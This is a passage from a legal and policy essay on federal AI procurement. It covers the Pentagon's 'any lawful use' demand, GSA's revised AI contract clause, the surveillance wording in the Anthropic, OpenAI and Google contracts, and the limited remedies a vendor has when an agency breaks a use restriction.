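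The commercial default appears to have survived so far. Tillipman described it as the rule under Part 12 in 2026, after these deviations had begun to apply. In August, she still found in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (2026) that the government bought most of its AI largely on the terms the market offered. That fits the rewrite's stated aim of making federal buying more commercial. However, a particular contract follows the version it incorporates.

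### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule

Hegseth's January memorandum gave officials until 8 July to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. He also told them to choose models whose usage policies would not interfere with lawful military work. Tillipman reads this instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, because a filter that blocks a lawful request restricts military use just as a contract term does. The reading is plausible, and if it is right, a vendor could agree to the required clause but still fall short of what Hegseth wanted by keeping such a filter.

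The memorandum was an order to the Pentagon's own staff, so it could not remove a restriction from a contract that a vendor had already signed. Under the FAR's standard commercial terms, changes require both parties' written agreement, so a contracting officer had to persuade the vendor or end the contract and buy from someone else. The older FAR text also required a waiver before officials could add terms inconsistent with customary commercial practice. Demanding "any lawful use" in every contract is hard to reconcile with that preference for commercial terms, though "other transaction" agreements avoid the problem.

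Anthropic refused the clause in February and lost the work. OpenAI accepted it, along with language on surveillance and weapons that was largely tied to existing law and policy. Officials were evidently willing to sign a contract that mentioned limits, as long as it did not give the vendor a separate right to forbid a lawful use. Tillipman suggests they also wanted to avoid the risk that a vendor would disable a model during an operation.

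Competition made the rule easier to impose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that at least one other company, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect offer to do "whatever you want". A vendor that expects a rival to accept the clause has less reason to hold out for a restriction, unless the department needs that vendor's model.

This approach departed from the Pentagon's own recent guidance. In August 2025 it had published a detailed guide to help contracting officers plan for and negotiate the intellectual property rights they needed in AI systems, such as the rights to maintain and upgrade them. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope argues that the department turned a coherent strategy into a conflicted one by pursuing its aims against Anthropic through threats and punishment. Later sections discuss whether that punishment was legal, but even a lawful threat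 of exclusion changes a negotiation. A smaller vendor that has seen what happened to Anthropic may never propose a restriction.

### GSA's clause for civilian purchases

On 6 March 2026, a week after the president's order against Anthropic, GSA proposed a contract clause that would have applied the Pentagon's rule to the contracts it manages for other agencies. The clause matters for domestic surveillance because the civilian agencies that buy Americans' personal data can order AI through GSA.

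Under GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the contractor gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause overrode any conflicting vendor terms because GSA treated it as part of the schedule of supplies and services, which ranks first when parts of a standard commercial contract conflict, well above the software licence. The clause also made a prime contractor responsible for the compliance of any company whose model it used, even if that company had not signed the contract.

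If the agency in the previous section that wanted profiles of 10,000 protesters had ordered a model under this clause, the vendor's ban on mass surveillance would not have restricted it, provided the analysis was lawful. If the vendor had run a filter to enforce the ban, the contractor would have been in breach. The draft was less clear about refusals that came from the model's training. It appeared to forbid them if they reflected vendor policy, but it also stated that the rule did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

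The March draft left vendors one way to get a surveillance restriction back into a contract. Its last paragraph allowed an agency and a contractor to agree to revise certain provisions, including the licence, for a particular order. The vendor would have had to persuade each agency, order by order, and without agreement the restriction would have stayed out.

Industry objected strongly. GSA extended the comment period, put off adding the clause to its schedule contracts and published a new version on 17 June. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) reports that the new version dropped both the lawful-use licence and the ban on refusals.

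| Term | March draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| What the government may use the model for | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of work in the contract or order |
| What the licence covers | The AI system, including its integration with government systems | Commercially available features needed for the contract |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Forbidden | No such ban |
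| Vendor terms that conflict with the clause | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
| Changes for a single order | By agreement between the parties | Only with the contracting officer's written authorisation |
| Rules on "unbiased" AI | "Commercial efforts" to comply | The contractor must ensure compliance |

The first change matters most. Under the June wording, if an agency placed an order for a model to summarise benefit claims, the licence would not allow it to profile protesters. If the order instead covered analysing public and purchased data, the licence might allow the profiling, and the clause could then override a vendor's ban on it. A vendor that wants to keep its restriction would have to check the scope of each order as well as its own policy.

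GSA's stricter rule on bias required models to be neutral and not to favour "ideological dogma", so an agency might also have challenged a refusal to profile protesters as ideological. Jenner & Block advised contractors to find out how their models handled politically sensitive queries and to keep records of any the models declined.

GSA released the final text in late September, after more than 75 further comments. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final text mostly dropped the language on unbiased principles. The contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". It can also suspend its use of a model at any time, including because it dislikes the model's refusals, but that power does not oblige the vendor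 to remove them.

Neither Will nor the law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), reports that the final clause restored the lawful-use licence or the ban on refusals, though either would have been the most controversial change in the text. The clause still prevails over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, including those that users accept by clicking, so a usage policy applies only where it is compatible with the clause.

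The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation. Contracting officers could use it before that date and may add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to its schedule contracts through an update on 6 November. The clause remains GSA policy until the agency withdraws it or makes it a regulation through formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. That rulemaking was still to come in late November, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026).

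The Pentagon's standing instruction is to demand "any lawful use". GSA proposed the same for the contracts it manages but then retreated, so a vendor has more room to keep a surveillance restriction in a civilian sale. How much room also depends on how the agency buys, since a civilian agency can sign its own contract outside GSA's and negotiate whatever terms it likes.

### Contracts in place of legislation

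Tillipman thinks vendors are entitled to restrict the government's use of their products, but she objects to relying on those restrictions to govern domestic surveillance, a practice she calls "regulation by contract". A statute applies to every agency within its terms until Congress changes it, whereas a contract binds only those who signed it, and they can amend it privately or end it. If one vendor forbids bulk analysis and another allows it, the agency has fewer suppliers to choose from but the same legal powers.

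She also objects to how the parties make these rules. OpenAI negotiated its Pentagon agreement in a few days, and Altman later admitted the company had rushed it. On 2 March he announced new surveillance terms by posting an internal memo on X, after a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. Public pressure may have improved the terms, but outsiders could read only the parts the company chose to publish. They had no formal way to comment on the draft or learn how the Pentagon would interpret it.

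Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government decides first whether its own conduct is lawful, and a vendor that disagrees usually has to seek a remedy afterwards. The rewrite of the FAR makes the terms of each contract matter more, because it removes standard rules that would otherwise fill gaps. Tillipman argues that agencies can also lose out, because commercial terms often lack the audit rights, transparency and protection against dependence on one supplier that agencies need. She considers this a more serious failure than vendors' restrictions.

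Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, also wants elected officials to make the rules. But he concludes that a vendor should permit whatever Congress has not forbidden, whereas Tillipman treats the lack of a law as a gap that Congress should fill. Her argument is no reason for a vendor to drop its restriction before Congress acts.

There is also a reasonable case for leaving use restrictions to negotiation. Vendors and agencies can agree on one this month, while Congress has spent years without passing a warrant requirement for purchased data. They can also fit the terms to the work, whereas a uniform rule has to anticipate different kinds of contracts. For example, a ban on profiling Americans has little effect on a contract for aircraft maintenance but may need careful exceptions in one for counterintelligence.

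Uniform government terms can be expensive too. Tillipman accepts that they may require vendors to build separate systems and controls. The software industry association BSA warned GSA that its draft clause would limit agencies' access to the most advanced products. The Professional Services Council (2026), which represents contractors, welcomed the June draft's narrower licence in its August comments. These groups have an interest in commercial terms, but their complaint about cost is credible because a company that sells one product to millions of customers has good reason to avoid maintaining another for the government.

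A uniform rule would not necessarily protect people from surveillance either. GSA's March draft was such a rule, and it would have overridden vendors' restrictions across the agency's AI contracts. Congress could do the same by statute. For someone who wants tighter limits on surveillance, the content of the public rule matters as well as who writes it.

Negotiation works best when its consequences fall on the people negotiating. If an agency and a vendor agree on a bad price or support arrangement, most of the harm falls on them. But the people whose movement data an agency buys take no part in the negotiation and usually have no right to enforce the result. They may benefit from a vendor's restriction, but the vendor can trade it away for a larger contract without asking them. On surveillance, therefore, Tillipman has the stronger argument about who should set the lasting rule, even if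 a contract is the only limit available now.

The way GSA drafted its clause suggests that procurement can be more open than the OpenAI negotiation was. GSA published its drafts, held a listening session and removed the two provisions that most threatened vendors' restrictions. It also adopted a definition, similar to one Tillipman had proposed, of when records of an agency's AI use reveal how the agency works. But GSA made these changes without Congress, and the coming rulemaking will open the text to revision again.

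## What the published surveillance clauses forbid

A surveillance restriction that stays in the contract after negotiation can still fail because of its wording. Outsiders can judge the wording only in part, because none of the companies has published its full contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI has released a few paragraphs. Court papers describe Anthropic's terms without reproducing them, and press reports quote one sentence of Google's.

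The missing pages could change the meaning of the published ones. A definition elsewhere in a contract might narrow a word such as "surveillance", and a term that sets which clauses take precedence might let "all lawful purposes" override a restriction. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept, a news site, obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The Pentagon had heavily redacted many of them, and it blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February amendment.

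Even the status of the released papers is uncertain. Biddle reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that a government lawyer confirmed one OpenAI document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI and the Pentagon say the document was a draft.

### Forbidding a use and restating the law

A clause adds a prohibition only if it forbids something the law allows. A ban on profiling Americans from purchased location records adds one because no statute clearly stops an agency from doing this, but a promise to conduct only lawful surveillance adds none. Amodei raised this problem in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, which became public during the litigation. He pointed out that US law permits domestic surveillance and complained that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our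 redlines", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

A clause that restates the law can still be useful to a vendor. If an agency's purchase of location records violates the Fourth Amendment, the people the agency tracked would ordinarily have to find out, show that the tracking had harmed them, and sue. The vendor would have no claim, because the agency did not search the vendor's own records. But if the agency had promised the vendor that it would comply with the Fourth Amendment, the purchase could also breach their contract, and the vendor could object as a party to it.

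The same is true of the Pentagon's internal rules. Outsiders generally cannot enforce a department manual in court, but if the Pentagon promises a vendor that it will follow the manual, it owes the vendor a duty to do so. That promise forbids only what the rules forbid, so if they allow bulk analysis, the Pentagon can conduct it without breaking the promise. If the rules' meaning is disputed, the vendor has to win the argument about surveillance law before it can show a breach of contract.

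### Anthropic's ban

Anthropic banned what the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described as "mass surveillance of Americans", and it clearly meant the ban to cover the lawful data purchases that Amodei had criticised. People briefed on the final talks told The New York Times that Michael wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, such as location and browsing records. Anthropic wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on such data.

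That history shows what Anthropic meant, but the public description of the ban doesn't define "surveillance". If the Pentagon had used Claude to profile the 10,000 protesters in the earlier example under the old terms, it could have argued that "surveillance" meant only collecting the records, which it had done without Claude.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for ordinary customers is much more precise. It forbids tracking people without their consent by monitoring their locations, online activities or associations, including "through analysis of previously collected data". It also forbids compiling dossiers to surveil people, and using the model to suggest whom the police should investigate. The policy permits aggregated or anonymised analysis, so a customer could still count the phones in the park, but could not identify and profile their owners.

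This policy does not automatically bind government customers, because Anthropic reserves the right to agree to different restrictions with them, as it did with the Pentagon. The public policy's most useful phrase, about previously collected data, applied to the Pentagon only if its version of the policy kept those words.

### OpenAI's first wording

OpenAI's original clauses, published on 28 February, let the Pentagon use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". In intelligence work, any handling of private information had to comply with the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance statutes, Executive Order 12333 and the relevant Pentagon directives. The clauses also barred the Pentagon from using the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", but qualified this ban with the phrase "as consistent with these authorities".

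Nearly all of this language restates existing rules. The Pentagon could say that monitoring is not "unconstrained" if an official has to approve each search. The listed authorities also do little to limit surveillance. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, points out that the government has collected data on millions of people under Executive Order 12333. "Private information" might not include records that anyone can buy. Axios' *Scoop* concluded that the wording left purchased location, browsing and financial data available for analysis.

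OpenAI read its contract differently, saying that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract made explicit that this was not a lawful use. Boaz Barak, a member of its technical staff, said in a public question-and-answer session that the agreement did not permit analyzing bulk data bought from brokers, and that the Pentagon shared this interpretation. But the contract language that OpenAI released contains neither the phrase "mass domestic surveillance" nor any reference to brokers. According to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*, Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, later acknowledged that the original wording had left too many questions open.

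### The amendment of 2 March

OpenAI then announced two more sentences. The first opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws" and concerns domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", for which the system "shall not be intentionally used". According to the second, the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including through the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

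The two sides had agreed on this language but not yet signed it when Axios reported it. In September an OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected the company's ban on mass domestic surveillance.

The amendment is an improvement because it names the purchased data that the first version left out. How much it forbids depends on several phrases that the published text does not define.

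Critics fear that the words "consistent with applicable laws" limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. OpenAI replies that the language makes explicit that nobody will use its tools for domestic surveillance of US persons. The clause's second sentence, which mentions purchased data, supports OpenAI's reading. Courts try to give every part of a contract some effect, and there would be little point in mentioning purchased data if the Pentagon could still analyse all the data it could lawfully buy.

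A middle reading is also possible, in which the opening words allow surveillance that a law specifically authorises, such as wiretapping a suspected spy under a court order, and the rest forbids surveillance that is legal only because no law prohibits it. This reading is consistent with both sentences and would forbid profiling the protesters.

The Pentagon may not see it that way. One of its officials told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Laperruque asks why the department would accept from OpenAI the limits it had just rejected from Anthropic. It may have thought the new language would not stop it from doing anything it wanted to do. It may also have objected partly to Anthropic itself, which the same official accused of pursuing "personal vendettas".

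Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, noticed that the second sentence says "the Department understands" the limitation to prohibit these things, rather than simply stating that it does. A government lawyer might argue that an understanding is weaker than a promise. This worry seems minor, because if the Pentagon put its interpretation in the contract, it would have trouble persuading a court later that it had meant something else.

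The more serious objection concerns the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", because intelligence agencies usually describe the Americans in their data as incidental. Laperruque gives the example of location data that US Special Operations Command bought from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one per cent of them were American, the military would have acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman thought the amendment better than the original but said that the government could "drive a truck through" the word "intentionally".

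That may be too pessimistic about some uses. The first sentence concerns how someone uses the AI system, so the reason for buying the data should not determine whether a use is forbidden. An analyst who asks a model to identify everyone at a protest in an American city is deliberately monitoring the people there, even if the agency bought the records to look for foreigners. The loophole is wider when the analyst really is looking for foreigners and the model also produces information about Americans. OpenAI has not explained publicly how it would treat that case.

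**"Commercially acquired personal or identifiable information"** closes the gap that "private information" left. "Identifiable" should cover phone records that carry an advertising identifier instead of a name, if the agency can work out the owner. A narrower reading would exclude records that the seller described as anonymous. Public posts that the agency collects for free, and tax or health records from another department, are not commercially acquired, but the clause might still cover them because it introduces purchased data with "including".

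**"U.S. persons and nationals."** Foreign students, people on work visas and undocumented immigrants are generally not US persons, so the clause would not cover them, although the Fourth Amendment protects many of them. "Nationals" adds few people beyond citizens. Anthropic's word, "Americans", is vaguer. An agency could try to avoid the clause by saying it was looking only for foreigners at the protest, but it would have to examine everyone's records to find them.

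The government has long argued that "surveillance" covers collecting communications but not searching them afterwards. Laperruque explains that it has used this argument to defend searching FISA databases for Americans. If the same definition applied to these clauses, the Pentagon could have a model use records it already held to profile visitors to a website, or to assess threats before sending troops to an American city.

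The amendment also covers "tracking" and "monitoring", and it refers to the "use" of purchased data as well as its procurement. Those words are hard to explain if the clause only restricts collection. Carson replies that tracking and monitoring might require repeated observation, in which case they would not include a single request for the names of people who attended a particular mosque and then booked a flight. Barak described the first version more broadly, saying that the system could not collect or analyse Americans' data "in an open-ended or generalized way". OpenAI could have removed much of the doubt by putting that sentence in the contract, or by borrowing the wording on previously collected data from its competitor's policy.

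### The intelligence agencies

OpenAI also announced the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under the agreement. Laperruque considers this a meaningful limit because those agencies buy a lot of data and hold large collections of intercepted communications.

Neither of the two sentences OpenAI quoted contains the exclusion, so outsiders cannot check its scope. OpenAI wrote that serving these agencies would require "a new agreement", but Altman referred to "a follow-on modification" of the contract. The difference could matter if a modification were quicker and attracted less attention. Laperruque also asks whether an intelligence officer on a joint task force could use the system, or whether the NSA could ask another part of the Pentagon to run a search on its behalf.

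Excluding the NSA by name would not exclude every organisation that works closely with it. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, reports that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command when it announced the NSA exclusion. Cyber Command conducts military operations online and is not an intelligence agency, but Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, used to lead both it and the NSA. Nothing public indicates that the command used OpenAI's models to watch Americans.

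### Whether the contract freezes the law

OpenAI claims its contract refers to surveillance laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change could not loosen the limits on its models. This would answer Samir Jain's objection that the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies. When people asked where the contract provided for this, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

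The published wording does not support her claim of frozen rules very well. "Applicable law" would normally mean whatever law applies when someone uses the system. OpenAI's clauses give a date for one Pentagon directive, on autonomous weapons, but for none on surveillance. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the statutes' names, and Congress has amended both laws many times. The two sides could have frozen the rules by writing that later amendments would not apply. OpenAI's private intention would carry little weight unless OpenAI could show that the Pentagon had shared it.

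Freezing the law could also work against people's privacy. After OpenAI signed, the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, which strengthened protection for location records. The Pentagon has to obey that ruling regardless of the contract, but if the contract does freeze the law as of February 2026, the Pentagon could argue that violating the newer rule did not breach the contract.

The March amendment depends less on this argument, because a new Pentagon policy cannot remove the ban if the amendment independently forbids deliberate tracking with purchased data. If the amendment only forbids what the law forbids, OpenAI needs the freeze and has shown no clear wording that provides it.

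### Google and the later agreements

Fortune (2026) reports that by early May, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had also agreed to let the Pentagon use their technology in classified systems for "any lawful purpose" or on similar terms. Only Google's surveillance wording has leaked.

The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Google and the Pentagon agreed that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance". The same sentence then mentions autonomous weapons and ends with "without appropriate human oversight and control". Reuters could not verify the report, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes that the full details are classified.

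If the quotation is accurate, Google's clause is weaker than OpenAI's amendment. Google's "should not" may express an expectation, while OpenAI's "shall not" ordinarily imposes a duty. The final phrase of Google's clause probably applies only to autonomous weapons, but it could also apply to surveillance, which would let the Pentagon profile a whole city as long as a person supervised the work.

The agreement reportedly gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. Critics cited in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* say this makes the limits largely symbolic. Even without a veto, Google could complain afterwards that the government broke a promise. But it would have a poor case against bulk analysis that the law permits, because the promise is weak and Google's right to object does not extend to lawful decisions. Google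 did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contract.

No surveillance clause from the xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft or Amazon agreements is public. Biddle found no oversight section in the released Google and xAI papers, but was still waiting for the documents on their classified deployments. The later contracts may contain limits that the public has not seen.

### The clauses applied to four cases

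The table compares the likely result under each clause. In every case the agency obtained the data lawfully, or at least no court had ruled against it.

| Use of the model | Anthropic's Pentagon ban | OpenAI, February | OpenAI, March | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling 10,000 protesters from purchased data | Forbidden, if analysis counts as surveillance | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden | Discouraged |
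| Searching foreign data that includes some Americans | Probably allowed | Allowed for a foreign intelligence purpose | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Tracking one named American suspect | Probably allowed | Allowed | Forbidden on its face, but disputed | Probably allowed |
| Police or immigration agency using its own contract | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

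In the foreign search, the harder question is what the analyst may do with the results. Suppose an analyst searches a worldwide set of phone locations for members of a foreign spy network, and the results include 3,000 Americans who stayed at the same hotels as the members. Anthropic's terms permitted foreign intelligence analysis, and OpenAI's amendment probably allows these incidental results. If the analyst then asks for a profile of each American, Anthropic's ban should apply, and so should OpenAI's unless "surveillance" covers only the collection of data.

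Anthropic banned only *mass* surveillance, so its Pentagon terms probably allowed the department to investigate a single suspect. OpenAI's amendment does not contain the word "mass", so, read literally, it would stop the Pentagon from using the model to track an American officer who was selling secrets, even with a court order. The Pentagon is unlikely to have intended that, which is a good reason to read "consistent with applicable laws" as some kind of exception. But an exception broad enough to allow this investigation could also allow bulk analysis of purchased records.

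Immigration and Customs Enforcement belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, so its own contract, not the Pentagon's agreements, would govern a model it bought for itself. Anthropic's general policy, if it applied, would forbid much of this work. OpenAI's general policy restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", but Gizmodo noted that this wording may not rule out legal monitoring.

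If ICE instead asked the Pentagon to run the search, OpenAI's amendment could apply, because it limits what the Pentagon does with the system regardless of who wants the result. The February text also bars using the system for domestic law enforcement, but this again mostly restates existing limits, because it makes an exception for what is permitted by other law and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military to enforce civilian law.

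### Defining mass surveillance

Pentagon officials had reason to complain about grey areas in Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance. "Mass" could refer to the number of people, the amount of data or the lack of suspicion. A numerical threshold would be easy to apply but easy to evade, since an agency could split a search of 10,000 people into batches. The threshold could also forbid a legitimate investigation of a large criminal network while allowing officials to profile 50 activists they simply disliked.

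A better test is whether the customer has grounds for suspicion. A clause might forbid the customer to use the model to search, combine or draw conclusions from records about identifiable people in the United States without a specific, documented reason to investigate each of them. It should apply regardless of how the customer obtained the records or which agency asked for the work. This would forbid profiling the protesters but allow the investigation of the officer selling secrets. It would also protect foreign students at the protest, whom a clause limited to "US persons" would not cover.

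A search for foreign targets would need its own rule, because an analyst often cannot tell in advance whose records a dataset contains. The clause could allow the initial search but require a separate reason to profile each American it turned up. Other exceptions would cover people who had consented, such as applicants for security clearances, and emergencies, such as searches for missing people after a hurricane.

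Every exception gives the two sides something else to argue about, and Michael objected to Anthropic's exceptions because nobody could foresee all the cases. Intelligence work also often begins without a suspect, when an analyst searches many records for a pattern that might reveal one. A suspicion test would prevent some of those searches on identifiable people in the United States. Drafters could allow more of them by letting the model look for patterns in records with identities removed, and requiring a specific reason before anyone linked a result to a person. They would have to decide how thoroughly to remove identities, since deleting names would not be enough.

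## What a vendor can win if the government breaks the restriction

Suppose a vendor's contract includes a well-drafted ban on profiling Americans, and a federal agency breaks it by profiling the 10,000 protesters in the earlier example. The vendor can bring a claim, but it will probably have to keep supplying the model during the dispute. If the vendor wins, it will usually get money rather than an order for the agency to stop, and perhaps very little, because the profiling may have cost the vendor nothing.

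### Bringing a claim

The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 governs disputes under most FAR contracts. The vendor would normally first tell the contracting officer, who manages the contract, about the breach and ask the agency to stop. If that fails, the vendor submits a formal written claim to the same officer within six years. For a claim above $100,000, the vendor must also certify that it is acting in good faith. The officer then issues a decision, which becomes final unless the vendor appeals or sues, according to SamSearch's *FAR 52.233*.

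The vendor can appeal within 90 days to a board of contract appeals, a tribunal that specialises in these disputes, or sue within 12 months in the US Court of Federal Claims. Either side can then appeal to the Federal Circuit, a specialised appeals court separate from the D.C. Circuit.

Under the rewritten text of FAR's *Part 33* (2025), a vendor bringing a claim must have suffered "some injury" from the agency's action, but the injury doesn't have to be financial. A claim can also ask for an interpretation of the contract, so the vendor could ask a board to declare that the ban covers the analysis of purchased location records. This may be the most useful remedy, because an agency that lost would find it hard to defend continuing the analysis. Boards and courts can decline to issue such declarations. They are wary of contractors who really want money, so a vendor that only wanted the profiling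 to stop would have a better case than most.

The standard disputes clause requires a vendor to keep working during any dispute "arising under" the contract. Lawyers have traditionally distinguished these disputes from breaches for which the contract provides no remedy, and a vendor might argue that a forbidden use is such a breach and entitles it to suspend service. But under FAR's *33.215 Contract clauses* (2026), an agency that needs uninterrupted performance uses a broader version of the clause, which also covers disputes "relating to" the contract. The Pentagon's supplement, *233.215 Contract clauses* (1991), prescribes the broader version when the contracting officer finds continued performance vital to national security. A contract for intelligence analysis could easily qualify.

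GSA's terms for commercial purchases are more explicit. Under GSAM's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), a software supplier may not unilaterally withdraw or suspend the government's rights unless the contract allows it. A supplier that believes an agency has broken the licence must keep performing while it pursues a claim. Vendors' usage policies often reserve the right to cut off customers who break the rules, but these terms override that right unless the rest of the contract preserves it.

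### Why courts seldom order an agency to stop

If a private company broke the same restriction, the vendor could ask a court for an injunction. But the federal government has sovereign immunity, so nobody can sue it without Congress's consent. In the Tucker Act of 1887, Congress consented to contract suits for money. The Court of Federal Claims now hears most of these suits, and it has only limited power to issue injunctions.

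The Court of Federal Claims can issue injunctions in bid protests, in which companies challenge how an agency awards a contract. But a company cannot use a protest to challenge how an agency acts under a contract the two have already signed. The Federal Circuit has also limited who can protest. In August 2025 the full court barred Percipient.ai, an AI developer, from protesting an intelligence agency's refusal to consider its commercial product, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Percipient.ai's Software Protest Blocked by Full Fed. Cir* (2025).

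Under the Administrative Procedure Act, ordinary federal courts can order agencies to obey statutes and the Constitution, but they generally cannot order an agency to keep a contractual promise, because they read the Tucker Act as ruling that out. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), the D.C. Circuit held that courts should decide whether a claim is "at its essence" contractual by looking at the source of the right and the type of relief. If a vendor's only complaint is that the agency broke a promise not to use its model for surveillance, the claim would almost certainly count as contractual. Adding a claim under the Privacy Act or the Fourth Amendment would rarely help, since the records are about other people, not the vendor. Anthropic could sue in an ordinary federal court in California because it was challenging the orders against it, not trying to enforce its contract.

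### Ending or changing the contract

The government can end most FAR contracts "for convenience", even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. It pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of ending the work, but not for the profit the contractor expected from the rest of the contract. A contractor can challenge the termination as made in bad faith, but courts presume that officials act in good faith, and few contractors overcome that presumption. A vendor that complains about surveillance therefore risks losing the remaining revenue from its contract. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* describes a proposed rule that would give contractors 90 days, instead of a year, to submit a settlement proposal after a termination.

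The government's power to order changes is a smaller threat to a use restriction. Under many non-commercial contracts, an agency can order changes to the work without the contractor's consent, within the contract's general scope. The contractor has to comply and can claim any extra cost. But the standard clauses cover matters such as specifications and the place of delivery, and they probably would not let an agency delete a limit on a software licence. Commercial contracts do not give the agency this power, so an agency that wants to remove a restriction would do better to threaten to end the contract.

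### Other transaction agreements and prime contractors

The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon used for its 2025 awards to AI companies. Tillipman explains that the parties can copy the Act's procedures but don't have to. Their rights to end the agreement and resolve disputes depend largely on what they negotiated.

A vendor with enough bargaining power might use this to negotiate a right to suspend the model if the agency could not explain a suspected breach within, say, ten days, or a right to have senior officials review the case. A vendor in a hurry might get only a promise to discuss disagreements. No official can agree to an injunction that Congress has not authorised, but a right to suspend service would matter more in practice because the vendor could use it without going to court. The vendor could probably still sue for money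 in the Court of Federal Claims, although judges have disagreed about how far the court's jurisdiction over these agreements extends.

A vendor that supplies its model through a prime contractor usually cannot bring a Contract Disputes Act claim in its own name, because it has no contract with the agency. It can ask the prime contractor to sponsor a claim, but the contractor would then be suing its own customer over the vendor's restriction. The law firm Wiley describes two other routes, a contract suit under the Tucker Act and a copyright claim, in *CAFC Releases Decision Addressing CBCA's Jurisdiction over Software Developers* (2024). The Federal Circuit decision covered in that article revived software developer Avue Technologies' attempt to bring its own claim under the Contract Disputes Act. The court held only that Avue had seriously alleged that it had a contract with the government,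 not that it had one.

The vendor can also sue the prime contractor, which has no sovereign immunity because it is a private company. If Palantir had promised Anthropic that its customers would not use Claude for mass surveillance, a court could in principle order Palantir to stop supplying Claude for that purpose. In this respect, an indirect sale might give the vendor a stronger remedy than a direct one. But the judge would weigh the public interest, and the government could object that an injunction would disrupt national security work.

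### The Navy and Bitmanagement

A dispute between the US Navy and Bitmanagement, a German software company, shows how little a vendor can recover even when it proves extensive misuse. As Judge Stark (2025) recounts in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States*, the company made BS Contact Geo, which the Navy used to view three-dimensional images of its bases. In 2008 the Navy bought licences, through a reseller, to install the program on 100 computers. In 2012 the two sides switched to a licence that let the Navy install it on any number of computers, provided no more than 20 people used it at once. The Navy agreed to enforce this limit with Flexera, a program that would count users and block any beyond the first 20.

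In 2013 the Navy began installing BS Contact Geo widely, and the program eventually became accessible on more than 429,000 computers. Flexera did not work as intended, so nothing enforced the limit. Bitmanagement sued in July 2016.

It sued for copyright infringement rather than breach of contract. Under a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1498(b), a copyright owner whose work the government infringes can sue only in the Court of Federal Claims. The owner can recover "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot make the government stop infringing.

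The trial court ruled for the Navy. In 2021 the Federal Circuit agreed that the Navy had an implied licence to copy the program widely, but held that using Flexera was a condition of that licence. This decided the case because a customer who breaks an ordinary promise in a licence faces only a contract claim, whereas breaking a condition can make the copying itself an infringement. The judges treated the use of Flexera as a condition because it was the only plausible reason the company would have allowed unlimited copying without further payment.

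Bitmanagement asked for $200 for each of 429,567 copies, or $85,913,400. The courts instead considered what licence the two sides would have negotiated in 2013 to cover the Navy's use. The trial judge decided that the Navy would have bought 597 more individual licences at $200 each and 100 more floating licences, each allowing one user at a time, at $350 each. That came to $154,400 (about 0.18 per cent of what the company wanted), plus compensation for delay.

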